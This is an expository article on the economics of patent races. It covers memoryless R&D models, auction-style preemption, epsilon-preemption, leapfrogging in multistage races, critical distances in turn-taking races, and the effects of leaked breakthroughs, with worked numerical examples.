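# Leads, leapfrogging and epsilon-preemption in multistage patent races

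## What a patent race is and what it means to be ahead

A patent race is a contest in which two or more firms pay for research and the first to make a discovery takes the reward. The losers get nothing, or much less, and no firm is refunded its research spending. The first influential mathematical models of such contests date from around 1980. Patents are only the clearest case. In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues pointed out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a patent does not generally keep imitators out, but that coming first still tends to pay far more than coming second. Much of the theory is about what rivals do once one of them is ahead. The follower may give up and let the leader finish without hurrying, both may keep competing to the end, or the lead may change hands.

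Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains the problem using a running race. Running is painful, and running faster is more painful. A runner who starts far behind may give up, believing that the leader would outrun any chase. The leader can then jog to the finish, and may never have to sprint despite being able to.

Some followers keep racing. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which responded by speeding up and moving its target date from 2005 to 2003. Celera started as the underdog but completed a draft in 2000 and, in Doraszelski's account, won.

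A *stage* in a patent race is one discrete step of research that a firm must complete before it can begin the next. *Experience* is accumulated research that raises a firm's present chance of success. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a firm succeeds now, given that it has not succeeded yet. A firm with a constant hazard rate of 0.25 a year waits four years for success on average. Independent rivals' hazard rates add up. If firm A has a constant rate of 0.3 a year and firm B has one of 0.2, the first discovery comes after two years on average (1 divided by 0.5), and A is first 60% of the time.

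### Races in which nobody can lead

The best-known early models, by Loury (1979), Lee and Wilde (1980) and Reinganum (*A Dynamic Game of R and D*, 1982), have rivals, a prize and uncertainty about when the discovery will come, but no leader.

In Loury's model each firm chooses its research effort once, at the start, and pays for it in a lump sum. If x is the firm's effort, which is also its hazard rate, X is the sum of all firms' hazard rates, V is the prize, r is the discount rate and c(x) is the cost, then the firm's expected payoff is xV/(r + X) − c(x). In Lee and Wilde's model the firm instead pays the cost continuously until some firm succeeds, so the payoff becomes (xV − c(x))/(r + X), less any fixed cost of entry. An extra rival lowers each firm's effort in Loury's model but raises it in Lee and Wilde's, although Vickers warns that this compares a lump sum with a yearly rate.

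In Lee and Wilde's version, suppose the prize is worth 1, the discount rate is 10% a year, a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 a year, and entry is free. A firm with no rival chooses a hazard rate of about 0.36 and expects to wait nearly three years. Two rivals each choose about 0.70, and the first discovery comes after less than nine months on average. Competition makes each firm work harder, but their effort stays constant over time. If neither has succeeded after ten years, both are still working at 0.70, and neither is any closer to a discovery than on the first day.

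The cause is the probability law in these models. The chance that z units of research are enough for success is 1 − e^(−z), so the chance that they are not enough is e^(−z). Now take a firm that has already spent u units and failed. The chance that another z units will also fail is

e^(−(u+z)) / e^(−u) = e^(−z),

and u has dropped out. One unit of research gives a newcomer a 63% chance of success. It gives a firm that has already sunk three fruitless units the same 63%. Somebody throwing a die for a six is in this position: an hour of failed throws brings the six no nearer. Mathematicians call the property memorylessness.

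Reinganum let firms adjust their effort during the race in response to both sides' accumulated knowledge, but in equilibrium their effort depended only on the date. She attributed this to memorylessness and warned that the result would not hold under other probability laws. Effort in her model rises over time, but Vickers traced the rise to her choice to discount costs but not the prize and to impose a fixed final date. When he discounted both and moved the final date far into the future, effort settled at Lee and Wilde's constant rate.

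Memorylessness is a fair approximation for a search made of unconnected trials, such as testing a vast stock of chemicals one by one. It is a poor one for work that builds on itself, because it ignores the past progress that could put a firm ahead. Vickers concluded that memoryless models are not properly models of races. Doraszelski includes past progress by using the hazard rate λu + γz^ψ, where u is now the firm's current effort, z is its accumulated knowledge, and λ, γ and ψ are constants. Here γ sets how much past work counts, and the memoryless models are the special case in which γ is zero.

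Past work can also matter when both firms face the same uncertainty. The early models treat each firm's uncertainty as independent of its rival's. Suppose instead that the discovery requires an unknown amount of knowledge that is the same for both firms. If the leader has reached five units without success, then five units are not enough, and a follower at three units has no chance until it passes five. The leader is therefore ahead even if its own prospects are no better than when it started.

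### Races that a single bid decides

*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) studies a memoryless contest much like Loury's, and also a contest with no uncertainty about discovery. In the second contest, the firm that spends the most always finishes first, and every firm loses what it spent. *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Gilbert and Newbery, 1982) treats the contest as an auction in which only the winner pays. In this auction, as in the contest without uncertainty, a tiny advantage can decide the outcome.

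In a simple example, a monopolist earns 100 if it keeps its market to itself. A challenger can enter only by winning a new patent, after which each firm would earn 40. The challenger will pay up to 40 for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to 60, the difference between 100 and 40, so it outbids the challenger and keeps its monopoly. If each firm would instead earn 49 after entry, the challenger will pay up to 49 and the monopolist up to 51, so the monopolist still wins every time, despite the smaller gap.

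This result is open to question because, when all bids are forfeit, it depends on who bids first. A monopolist that bids first must bid the challenger's full valuation to keep it out. If the challenger bids first, it bids nothing, since any sensible bid would be beaten, and the monopolist wins for next to nothing. Vickers found it unfortunate that moving second should be an advantage in a model of a race. If two firms that value the prize equally bid at the same time, no pair of definite bids is stable. Each has to pick its bid at random between zero and the value of the prize, and on average they spend that full value between them.

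Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on the unstated assumption that firms cannot sell patents to each other. If they can, an entrant that is better at developing the technology always wins the race. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, argued that the monopolist wins less than half the time when discovery is uncertain. Gilbert and Newbery answered that the order of moves, not the uncertainty, explained the difference.

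The main problem for studying leads is that each firm bids only once, so no firm can fall behind, see that it has, and decide whether to continue.

### Between the two extremes

In a multistage patent race, past work counts, luck can still affect the outcome, and firms decide as they go whether to continue. Fudenberg and colleagues wanted models in which nearly level rivals compete hard and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. They contrasted this with epsilon-preemption, in which any lead, however small, makes the follower quit at once. They traced the difference to whether the follower can leapfrog, meaning pass the leader in progress and become the favourite.

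Firms have reason to consider quitting only if the prize is too small to support two complete research programmes. A *natural-monopoly race* is one that is profitable for a single firm but unprofitable for both if two stay to the end. Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs each firm 10 a year, and there is no discounting. The first five years are groundwork with no chance of success, and after that each firm's hazard rate is 0.5 a year. A firm on its own expects to finish after seven years and spend 70, for a gain of 30. If two firms start on the same day and both persist, the first discovery comes after six years on average. Each expects to spend 60 for an even chance of winning 100, an expected loss of 10.

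The general condition compares two sums over time. Let μ(t) be the hazard rate of a firm that has been at work for t years, c its yearly cost, and M(t) the total of its hazard rates up to that point, so that e^(−M(t)) is the chance that a lone firm has still not succeeded. The race is a natural monopoly if

∫ e^(−rt − M(t)) (μ(t)V − c) dt > 0 and ∫ e^(−rt − 2M(t)) (μ(t)V − c) dt < 0.

The two expressions differ only in the 2, which reflects the second firm's chance of ending the race. A rival has little effect on the early, loss-making years but makes the firm less likely to reach the later ones, when μ(t)V exceeds c and the research is profitable. This effect requires a hazard rate that rises with experience. If the rate is constant, μV − c has the same sign in every year, so if entry costs nothing, a race that is profitable for one firm is also profitable for two working at the same intensity.

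Which firm quits depends on which threats are believable. Economists usually look for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each firm's plan is its best choice from every point the race could reach. They find it by *backward induction*, working from the last decision to the first. In the race just described, a firm gains 30 if it races alone, and each firm loses 10 if both race. Suppose A decides first whether to commit to the whole programme, and B sees that decision before making its own.

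1. If A has gone in, B would lose 10 by joining and nothing by staying out, so B stays out.
2. If A has stayed out, B gains 30 by going in, so B goes in.
3. A foresees both responses, compares 30 with nothing, and goes in.

B might announce beforehand that it will enter whatever happens. If A believed this, A would stay out, and neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan. The two plans are therefore an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. They fail the stricter test because B would not want to carry out its threat if A had already committed itself. The stricter test matters in patent races because without it, as Fudenberg and colleagues note, even a follower could frighten off a leader.

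### Three ways to measure a lead

In that small example, the order of decisions settled the outcome. In a race where both firms keep deciding, the outcome has to depend on their positions instead. A firm's position can mean the number of stages it has completed, its current hazard rate, or the estimated time it still needs to finish.

In a one-stage race between firms with the same technology and the same fixed effort, the choice of measure hardly matters. Neither firm has completed a stage, and the one with more experience has both the higher hazard rate and the shorter expected time to finish. With several stages and different methods of research, the measures can rank the firms differently. Suppose a project has three stages, and firm A has completed two but has a slow method for the last, with a hazard rate of 0.2 a year. Firm B has completed only one. Its hazard rate is 1.0 a year on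 its present stage and will be 0.5 on the last.

| Measure | Firm A | Firm B | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages completed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | A |
| Hazard rate on the present stage | 0.2 a year | 1.0 a year | B |
| Expected time to finish | 5 years | 3 years | B |

If both firms carry on to the end, B wins about 60% of the time, so counting stages gives the wrong favourite. Hazard rates can mislead too. If B's method for the last stage were as slow as A's, B would still have the higher rate today, but it would need six years on average to finish and would win only about 42% of the time. It also matters which event a hazard rate refers to. The table gives each firm's chance of completing its current stage. The chance of winning the prize now is 0.2 a year for A and zero for B, which has another stage to complete first.

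Fudenberg and colleagues measure a lead by expected time to discovery, assuming that both firms incur the same costs. This separates a firm's position in the race from its current effort. A firm that halves its research budget will finish later, but it keeps the knowledge it already has, so the cut should not change its measured position.

In work with Christopher Harris, Vickers found that the lead needed to make a follower give up depends not only on each firm's distance from the finish, but also on how much it values the prize, how heavily it discounts the future and how efficient it is at research. A firm that is nearer the finish may not deter its rival if it has little to gain from winning.

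## When any lead, however small, ends the race

Epsilon-preemption is named after the Greek letter ε, which mathematicians use for an arbitrarily small quantity. In the first proposition of Fudenberg and colleagues, so small a lead makes the follower quit, even though discovery is random and the follower would win almost half the time by staying in. This would be less surprising in a contest without luck, such as an auction in which the higher bid always wins.

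### A head start of one month

The proposition concerns two firms with the same technology, one of which starts before the other. It has six premises:

- Research pays for one firm on its own.
- Research loses money for both firms if both stay to the end.
- A firm's hazard rate rises with its experience.
- Each firm works at one fixed pace or not at all. Experience is then just time spent on research, and a late starter cannot pass a rival that keeps going.
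- Each firm can see how much experience the other has.
- A firm that stops is out for good.

The first two premises make this a natural-monopoly race. Under all six premises, the race has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the early starter does research until it succeeds and the other firm drops out immediately, whatever the length of the head start.

The natural-monopoly race from the previous section illustrates this. It has a prize of 100, a yearly cost of 10 and five years of groundwork. Its hazard rate rises in a single jump, whereas the published proof assumes a smooth rise, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose firm A starts one month before firm B. If both stayed to the end, A would expect to lose about 8 and B about 12.

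These expected losses shrink as the firms get through the groundwork, because money already spent no longer affects the decision to continue. At some level of experience, a firm can expect to break even from that point on, even if its rival never quits. That level depends on the rival's experience, and plotting the two against each other gives the *break-even curve*. In this example, the curve runs through the following points.

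| Rival's experience | Experience a firm needs to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 years |
| 1 year | 1.00 years |
| 2 years | 1.64 years |
| 3 years | 2.19 years |
| 5 years or more | 2.80 years |

Two firms that are level in the race break even once each has done a year's work. A firm that has done 2.8 years' work can afford to continue no matter how much its rival has done.

While both firms work, they gain experience at the same rate, so A stays exactly one month ahead. That means A reaches its break-even point first, about ten months after it started. B has then done nine months and would expect to lose about 4 by going on to the end. It would have to hold out for another five months or so to reach its own break-even point. Backward induction does the rest:

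1. From month ten, A will not quit, since it expects no loss even if B stays.
2. B therefore has to choose between losing about 4 and stopping, so it stops by month ten at the latest.
3. Before month ten, A knows that B will soon be gone. Waiting until then costs A about 8, and it is then alone with a project worth about 38. So A does not quit early either.
4. B can work all this out at the start. It knows that A will never quit, so it never begins.

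In this example, A can afford to wait the whole ten months. That isn't always true, so the published proof works back in smaller steps. Suppose there were a last date on which A might quit. After that date A would stay for good, so B would have to give up by then. But just before that date, A would be about to have the race to itself at almost no further cost, so quitting would be foolish. Therefore no such date exists, and A never quits.

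If B raced A to the end, it would win about 48% of the time. If A's head start were one day instead of one month, B's chance would be 49.9%, and it would still drop out. B drops out because it has no hope of making A quit, not because its chance of winning is poor. Even two exactly level firms, with an even chance each, would each expect to lose 10 by racing to the end. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore distinguish leapfrogging from winning from behind by a lucky discovery. B could make such a discovery, but it cannot overtake A in experience, and only overtaking would give A a reason to quit.

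Doraszelski lists the paper among deterministic races, in which firms move from one stage to the next without luck. That description fits only part of Proposition 1, where experience grows predictably but discovery involves luck.

### What happens without each premise

If research is unprofitable even for a lone firm, no firm starts. If it is profitable for two competing firms, a small lead no longer ends the race. With a prize of 140 instead of 100 in the example, firm B, a month behind, expects to gain about 7.6 even if A never quits, so it stays in. A could still preempt B, but it would need a head start of about four and a half months.

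The premise about experience is harder to remove on its own, because a constant hazard rate also eliminates leads and, if entry is free, the natural monopoly.

The result does not require a fixed pace of research. In another model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms can speed up at extra cost, and the follower still quits at once if the leader can see its rival's effort without delay, because the leader can then respond to any acceleration by accelerating too. The leader must be able to ensure that it stays ahead, which it cannot do if research comes in stages and a lucky breakthrough can carry the less experienced firm past it.

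A leader also cannot end the race with a small lead if it sees its rival's work only after a delay, because a follower close behind could draw level before the leader responded. Proposition 1 rules this out by assuming that firms can see each other's experience. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) drops that assumption and gives each competitor private information that changes at random over time, as it would when firms improve their innovations.

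The rule that a firm that stops is out for good has little effect, though it looks severe, because a firm that pauses only damages its own position. The model includes the rule because a race with no final date could otherwise support arrangements in which firms restrain each other with threats about the distant future. Fudenberg and colleagues say they do not need it when time is discrete and the game has a final period.

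The proof also depends on two assumptions not on the list: firms cannot commit themselves in advance, and they are equally efficient. If B could irrevocably commit to staying until the end, A would instead face a certain expected loss, and the follower could drive out the leader. If the firms differ in efficiency, each is unlikely to know its rival's costs and prospects exactly, so both may continue for a while until it becomes clear which is more efficient or more motivated. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that this produces a period of real competition followed by an exit, without either firm having to overtake the other.

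### A race in which the racers take turns

Firms in Proposition 1 decide only whether to carry on. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) let firms also choose how fast to go and removed all luck. Two racers start at known distances from a finishing line and take turns to bid, with a larger bid moving a racer further. Neither racer gets a bid back, and the first to reach the line takes the prize. The racers may differ in where they start, how much they value the prize, how patient they are, and how far a given bid takes them. Vickers sets out the full argument in his thesis.

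The solution uses a series of *critical distances* for each racer. The first is the greatest distance from which the racer can finish in one bid without paying more than the prize is worth. The second is the greatest distance from which it can get within the first critical distance in one bid and then continue at its own pace without losing money overall. Each later distance depends on the previous one in the same way.

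In symbols, let w(a) be the distance covered by a bid of a, and V the value of the prize. Let ρ be the discount factor between one of a racer's turns and its next, so that a gain of 1 next turn is worth ρ now. Let F(x) be the value of being at distance x with no rival in the race. Then, as long as the distances keep growing,

C₁ = w(V), and Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ + w(ρF(Cₙ₋₁)) for n = 2, 3, and so on.

The second formula says that a racer at Cₙ can just afford to spend everything it expects to gain later on reaching Cₙ₋₁ now.

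Suppose two equal racers compete for a prize of 16, with a discount factor of 0.9. Progress is the square root of the bid, so moving a distance x in one turn costs x². A racer willing to pay the full value of the prize can move a distance of 4 in one turn, which is the first critical distance.

The second critical distance depends on the value of being alone at distance 4. Small steps cost less in total than one big one, but they delay the prize. Finishing in one bid has a net value of zero, two bids 6.82, three 8.18, four 8.27 and five 7.93, so the best plan is four bids. Discounted by one turn, its value is 7.45, and a bid of that size covers 2.73. The second critical distance is therefore 4 + 2.73 = 6.73. From there, a lone racer's best plan takes seven bids and is worth 3.89, which puts the third distance at 8.60. The fourth is 9.88. Later distances approach 12.65, where even a racer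 with no rival could not profit from the race.

The outcome depends on where the two racers stand in relation to these distances.

| Nearer racer | Further racer | Lead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 | The nearer racer wins unopposed |
| 6.7 | 6.8 | 0.1 | The nearer racer wins unopposed |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | Whoever moves first wins |
| 4.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 | Whoever moves first wins |
| 13 | 14 | 1 | Neither racer moves |

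When the racers are at 6.5 and 7, the critical distance of 6.73 lies between them. Harris and Vickers call such a position the nearer racer's *safety zone*. Suppose the racer at 7 has the first turn. Getting within 4 of the line would cost it 9, more than the 7.45 it could then hope for. A shorter move would leave it between 4 and 6.73, and the racer at 6.5 would respond by moving to 4 for 6.25, a worthwhile move. Since any move would be wasted, the racer at 7 never moves. The other racer then finishes in seven turns, beginning with a bid of only 0.44, exactly as if it had no rival.

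Racers at distances of 5 and 6 are in a *trigger zone*, where no critical distance separates them and the first to move wins. If the racer at 6 has the first turn, it bids 4 to move to a distance of 4. (By convention, a racer that would exactly break even goes ahead.) Its rival at 5 cannot now finish in one turn for less than 25, and if it moved to within 4 of the line, the first racer would finish on its next turn. So the rival gives up, despite having started nearer the line. The winner then slows down, but its large first bid leaves it with about 3.4, compared with 4.9 for a lone racer, whose first bid would have been about 0.6.

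A lead settles the race if a critical distance lies between the racers. A lead of 0.5 can therefore settle it when a lead of 1 does not, and a lead of 0.1 can settle it when one of 2.6 does not.

### Threats that nobody carries out

Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, describes a simpler version in which racers move in whole steps. Each racer values the prize at between 6 and 7, and on each turn can take one step at a cost of 1, take two steps at a cost of 4, or stay put. The race ends if both stay put on consecutive turns. If both start three steps from the finish line, the first to move wins by taking one step at a time, and the other never moves. The winner spends 3, as much as it would have spent racing alone.

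The loser stays put because, if it took a step after the winner's first, the winner would take two steps at once and finish, at a total cost of 5. The winner's past spending would not affect that decision. For example, when both racers start four steps away, the first mover opens with two steps. If its rival unexpectedly takes two steps as well, the first mover should pay for two more, even though its total bill of 8 is more than the prize is worth. It would lose between 1 and 2 by finishing, but 4 by stopping.

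A racer therefore needs more money than it ever expects to use. In the race from three steps away, without a debt limit, the first mover wins and spends only 3. But if it can never be more than 3 in debt, it cannot afford a double step, so its rival can cover the three steps in two turns for 5 and win. The first mover foresees this and stays put, and the rival wins at a leisurely pace.

Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, found the same in a related contest with no finishing line. Two bidders take turns to raise their bids, both forfeit what they bid, and a bidder who fails to keep up loses. If bidders can raise only by the smallest possible amount and have unlimited funds, there are equilibria in which the less keen bidder is certain to win. If they can raise by any amount, and their valuations are not almost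 identical, the keener bidder always wins. It wins because it is able to make a large raise, even though it never makes one.

Limited budgets can overturn that result. Suppose bids are in whole units, and the first bidder values the prize at slightly over 9 and has 60 to spend. The second values it at slightly over 10 and has 50. Either could pay for the prize several times over, but the first bidder wins because the second would run out of money sooner in a long bidding war. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that Leininger had published essentially the same results in 1991. These results imply that access to finance can decide who wins a patent race even when the research itself turns out to be cheap.

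### When the racer further back is really ahead

So far the racers have differed only in position. If they differ in other ways, each has its own critical distances, and the racer closer to the finish line is not necessarily the effective leader.

The simplest case is when the racers value the prize differently. If racer A is as before but B values the prize at 25 instead of 16, B's first critical distance is 5, while A's is still 4. Suppose A is 4.2 from the finish line and B is 4.8. B is further away, but it could finish in one bid for about 23, which is less than 25. A would have to pay nearly 18 for a prize worth 16. If A moved to within 4, B would finish on its next turn. A therefore gives up, and B proceeds at its own pace.

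Greater efficiency has the same effect. If A and B both value the prize at 16, but each of B's bids takes it 25% further than the same bid would take A, B's first critical distance is again 5, and B again wins from behind.

Patience has no effect on the first critical distance, because a racer that finishes in one bid does not have to wait. But the second critical distance rises from 6.73 to about 7.60 when the discount factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9. A patient racer at distance 7.5 therefore beats an impatient one at 6.8.

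Vickers thought these factors would tend to favour established firms. A firm that already has a sales network does not need to build one to profit from a new product, so the patent is worth more to it. It may also have more research experience and cheaper finance. In his model, these advantages could discourage a newcomer from entering the race.

An incumbent may care only about keeping the patent from the challenger. Vickers and Harris analysed that case separately, without discounting. Suppose that a bid equal to the full value at stake moves either racer a distance of 4. The incumbent's critical distances are then 4, 8, 12 and so on. The challenger's first is also 4, but the gaps between its later ones are less than 4 because, unlike the incumbent, it has to hold something back for the rest of the race. Once the incumbent can beat any attempt by the challenger to finish, the challenger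 stops trying and the incumbent can stop too. Nobody finishes the race, and the invention never appears, even if the challenger could have produced it profitably without a rival.

### What happens as the turns get shorter

The trigger zones are an awkward feature of the model, since real firms do not take turns and there is no obvious reason why one of them should move first. Vickers showed that the zones disappear as turns become more frequent, provided that packing more spending into less time covers ever less ground. In the example, covering the same distance in a turn a quarter as long costs four times as much. The first critical distance therefore falls from 4 to 2 when turns are four times as frequent, and to 0.4 when they are a hundred times as frequent, and the later critical distances also move closer together.

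In the limit, the trigger zones shrink to a single line separating the positions where A wins from those where B wins. Unless the race starts exactly on this line, one racer gives up immediately and it does not matter who moves first. This is epsilon-preemption again, except that the lead depends on value, patience and efficiency as well as distance.

If two racers are equally patient and efficient, and their progress is the square root of their spending, the winner is the one with the smaller ratio of distance from the finish line to the square root of the value it puts on the prize. A racer that values the prize four times as much as its rival can therefore start almost twice as far away and still win unopposed.

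Vickers's thesis also gives a straight dividing line for racers with different discount rates, but that line satisfies his equation only when the rates are equal. When they differ, the correct line is curved. Suppose both racers value the prize at 16, and one discounts the future at 4% per unit of time and the other at 16%. The patient racer at a distance of 8 from the finish is then level with the impatient one at 6.4. Patience gives almost no advantage close to the finish, where the patient racer at a distance of 1 is level with the impatient one at 0.975.

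Vickers says that the theorem extends straightforwardly to more than two racers, though he does not write out the proof. On the same reasoning, if three equal racers in the original example stood at 6.5, 7 and 8, the first would win unopposed because it alone is within 6.73, and adding more racers behind it would not make it speed up.

Taking turns is still a substantial assumption. Harris and Vickers adopted it because, when both racers bid at once, there is no equilibrium in which each makes a definite bid, and they could not find one with random bids. Their racers also know everything about each other, including costs and valuations. Osborne suggests that uncertainty about the rival might keep both racers active. A racer that does not know its rival's costs may reasonably think it has a chance of winning, at least until it has watched the rival for a while.

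Harris and Vickers concluded that the potential competition an incumbent monopolist faces in a patent race may matter little or not at all. Some real contests look different. In 2000 Transmeta introduced an Intel-compatible chip that used unusually little power. Doraszelski recounts that Intel promised a processor to match it by mid-2001 and announced technologies for 2002 or 2003 that were meant to put Intel in front. Intel may have been the effective leader all along, if it had more to lose or could do the research more cheaply. But then the model implies that Transmeta should never have entered the race.

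## How a breakthrough lets the follower overtake

Transmeta's entry is less puzzling if research comes in steps and no firm can predict when it will complete one. A newcomer that starts behind may complete a step first, and the established firm may then have to consider giving up. After such leapfrogging, the old leader is still in the race but no longer the favourite, whereas a lucky win from behind would end the race. Fudenberg and colleagues built their second model around this possibility, dividing the research into two stages while each firm still works at a fixed pace.

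### A race in two stages

The first stage produces a preliminary discovery, here called the breakthrough, such as the concept for a research programme. The second stage turns it into a patentable design. A firm must make the breakthrough before it can begin the second stage, and must complete that stage to win the prize. Both firms know immediately when either makes the breakthrough.

Let V be the prize, θ a firm's hazard rate in the second stage, c₂ its yearly cost there and r the discount rate. A firm alone in the second stage gains θV − c₂ a year on average until it succeeds, so its position is worth

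(θV − c₂)/(r + θ).

If both firms are in the second stage, the race ends twice as fast, and each firm's position is worth

(θV − c₂)/(r + 2θ).

Suppose the prize is 20, the second stage has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year and costs 2 a year, and there is no discounting. The second stage is then worth 16 to a firm alone in it, or 8 to each of two firms sharing it. The first stage has a constant hazard rate of 0.2 a year and costs 2.8 a year. A lone firm expects to spend 14 on the first stage to reach a position worth 16, so its expected gain is 2.

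If two firms start together, the first breakthrough comes after two and a half years on average, and each firm has spent 7 by then. What happens next depends on what the firm without the breakthrough does.

- **Both stay to the end.** The firm behind pays 2.8 a year for a 0.2 chance of drawing level, which would be worth 8. Meanwhile its rival has a 0.5 chance a year of ending the race. The position of the firm behind is worth (0.2 × 8 − 2.8)/(0.2 + 0.5), or −1.71, and the position of the firm ahead is worth 13.71. Each firm has an even chance of either position, so each expects 6 minus the 7 it has spent, a loss of 1.
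- **The firm behind quits.** One firm gets a position worth 16 and the other gets nothing. Each expects 8 minus 7, a gain of 1.

From that point on, staying costs the firm behind 1.71 and quitting costs it nothing, so it quits. Both firms can foresee this, but both enter. Although the race is a natural monopoly, they compete until one of them makes the breakthrough.

The result changes with the yearly cost of the first stage.

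| First-stage cost per year | Each firm's gain if both stay to the end | What happens | Each firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.79 | Both stay to the end | 4.79 |
| 2.0 | 1.57 | The firm behind quits at the breakthrough | 3.00 |
| 2.8 | −1.00 | The firm behind quits at the breakthrough | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | −3.25 | Neither firm starts | 0 |

At a cost of 1, the firm behind stays in, but the race is no longer a natural monopoly. At a cost of 2, two complete research programmes would also be profitable when judged from the start, but the firm behind still quits because by then the chance of drawing level is worth only 1.6 a year.

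In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1985) found the same rule in a two-stage race where firms choose how hard to work. The follower compares the lowest average cost of obtaining a breakthrough with the value of drawing level. Here a breakthrough costs 14 on average when the first stage costs 2.8 a year, and 5 when that stage costs 1 a year. Drawing level is worth 8 in both cases.

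### When one firm starts ahead

If the first-stage hazard rate is constant, neither firm leads until one makes the breakthrough. In Proposition 2, Fudenberg and colleagues therefore assume that the first-stage hazard rate rises with experience, the second-stage rate is constant, and one firm has a head start.

The outcome depends on a cut-off, the amount of first-stage experience at which a firm would just break even by continuing after its rival's breakthrough. Let μ(w) be the hazard rate of a firm with w years of first-stage experience, c₁ the yearly cost and W the value of sharing the second stage. The cut-off w* solves

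∫ e^(−(r + θ)s − N(s)) (μ(w* + s)W − c₁) ds = 0,

where the integral runs over all future time s, and N(s) is the total of the firm's own hazard rates over the s years after it reaches w*. A firm with less experience than w* quits if its rival makes the breakthrough, and a firm with more stays. If the hazard rate never rises far enough, there is no such level and the firm behind always quits.

The race has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the follower does one of three things:

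1. It quits at once.
2. It stays until the leader's experience reaches the cut-off, then quits if neither firm has made the breakthrough.
3. It stays throughout, unless the leader makes the breakthrough before the follower has reached the cut-off.

A follower can profit from staying in the race because it may make the breakthrough first. Suppose the first stage still takes five years on average, but the first six months are groundwork with no chance of success. Firm A starts one month before firm B. B has a 49% chance of making the breakthrough first and an expected gain of about 0.27, so it enters. If B makes the breakthrough first, it needs two more years on average to finish, while A needs six and a half. B would win about 85% of the time if both continued. A quits, because a breakthrough would cost it 12.6 on average and drawing level with B is worth only 8.

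B's chances are hardly better than the 48% it had in the one-stage race, but there it had no way to make A quit.

The other two outcomes can occur only if experience eventually makes a large difference in the first stage. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 a year for the first five years of work and 0.5 after that. The cut-off is then about 4.2 years. If B is one month behind, both firms start, and an early breakthrough by either drives out the other. If neither has succeeded by the time both have passed 4.2 years of work, both stay in the race to the end.

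If B starts three years behind, it enters, works for about 15 months and then quits unless one of the firms has made the breakthrough. By then A has reached the cut-off and B can no longer drive it out, so a breakthrough that would have been worth 16 to B the day before is now worth about 12.7. Since B is still years away from the higher hazard rate, its chance of a breakthrough no longer justifies the cost. Fudenberg and colleagues compare this to a race for a patent that loses value over time, for instance because a substitute is coming.

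If the order of the stages is reversed, so that the first has a constant hazard rate and the second a rising one, both firms do first-stage research. After one firm makes a breakthrough, the other quits either at once or after a set time without success.

In all these races, either firm could win because neither knows who will make the breakthrough, and the contest often ends when one of them does. This can happen even if progress doesn't come in two large steps. Lippman and McCardle (1987), in *Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning*, found that when firms are identical and their learning is random, the leader never quits and the follower quits only after falling significantly behind. If the firms differ in efficiency or in how much they value the invention, the leader may quit instead.

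### A nearly certain first stage

Dividing research into stages does not give the follower a chance to overtake if firms can predict when they will finish each stage. If the first stage took exactly five years, a follower who started one month behind would always finish it one month after the leader.

Much less certainty than that is enough to end the race. Keep the average at five years and the yearly cost at 2.8, but let the first g years be groundwork. Two firms that start almost level, knowing that the loser of the first stage will quit, each expect to gain

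8 − 2.8 × (g + (5 − g)/2) = 1 − 1.4g.

This falls to zero when g is about 0.7, or eight and a half months. With a full year of groundwork, each firm expects to lose 0.4, so by the argument of Proposition 1 the follower never starts. Epsilon-preemption returns even though progress in the other four years of the first stage still depends purely on chance.

The groundwork has this effect because a second firm does not shorten it, so both firms must pay for all of it. When progress is random, by contrast, a second firm makes the first breakthrough come sooner, and the two firms share the cost of waiting for it. In the original example, they spend 14 between them, the same as a lone firm. The threshold depends on how profitable the research is. At a first-stage cost of 2.5 a year, it doubles to about 1.4 years.

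### A breakthrough that leaks

A breakthrough may not decide the race if the rival can copy it. In the original example, with a constant hazard rate and a cost of 2.8 a year, an immediate leak of the first-stage result would let the rival begin the second stage, even if it had done no first-stage research.

Each firm then gets a position worth 8, whichever firm made the breakthrough. A firm working alone would spend 14 to obtain it. If its rival were working, the firm would do better to wait and get the 8 without spending anything. So neither firm starts, although the project would be worth 2 to a single firm that could keep its result secret.

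If the result leaks only with probability q, waiting while the rival works is worth 8q. Joining in is worth 1 whatever q is, because a leak only moves value from one firm to the other. A firm that works alone while its rival waits expects 2 − 8q. This gives three cases:

- If q is below 1/8, both firms do first-stage research.
- If q is between 1/8 and 1/4, one firm does the research and the other waits for the leak.
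- If q is above 1/4, neither firm starts.

Bloch and Markowitz (1996), in *Optimal Disclosure Delay in Multistage R-and-D Competition*, found an outcome like the middle one in a race where firms must disclose intermediate results after a delay. For some parameter values, only one firm invests in the early stages and the second joins later.

If only a firm already doing first-stage research can use a leak, neither firm gains by waiting, so both do the research. If a leak is certain, the firms start the second stage level, and the race depends only on who makes the final discovery.

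A leader may also share its result on purpose. Grossman and Shapiro asked when a licence would raise the two firms' combined profits. In the example, without discounting, a licence would leave them unchanged, since two positions worth 8 each equal one worth 16. With a discount rate of 5% a year, a lone firm's position is worth about 14.5 and two shared positions about 15.2 in total, so both firms can gain from a licence at some price. If firms can also choose their effort, a licence has a further drawback, because they compete hardest when both are in the second stage.

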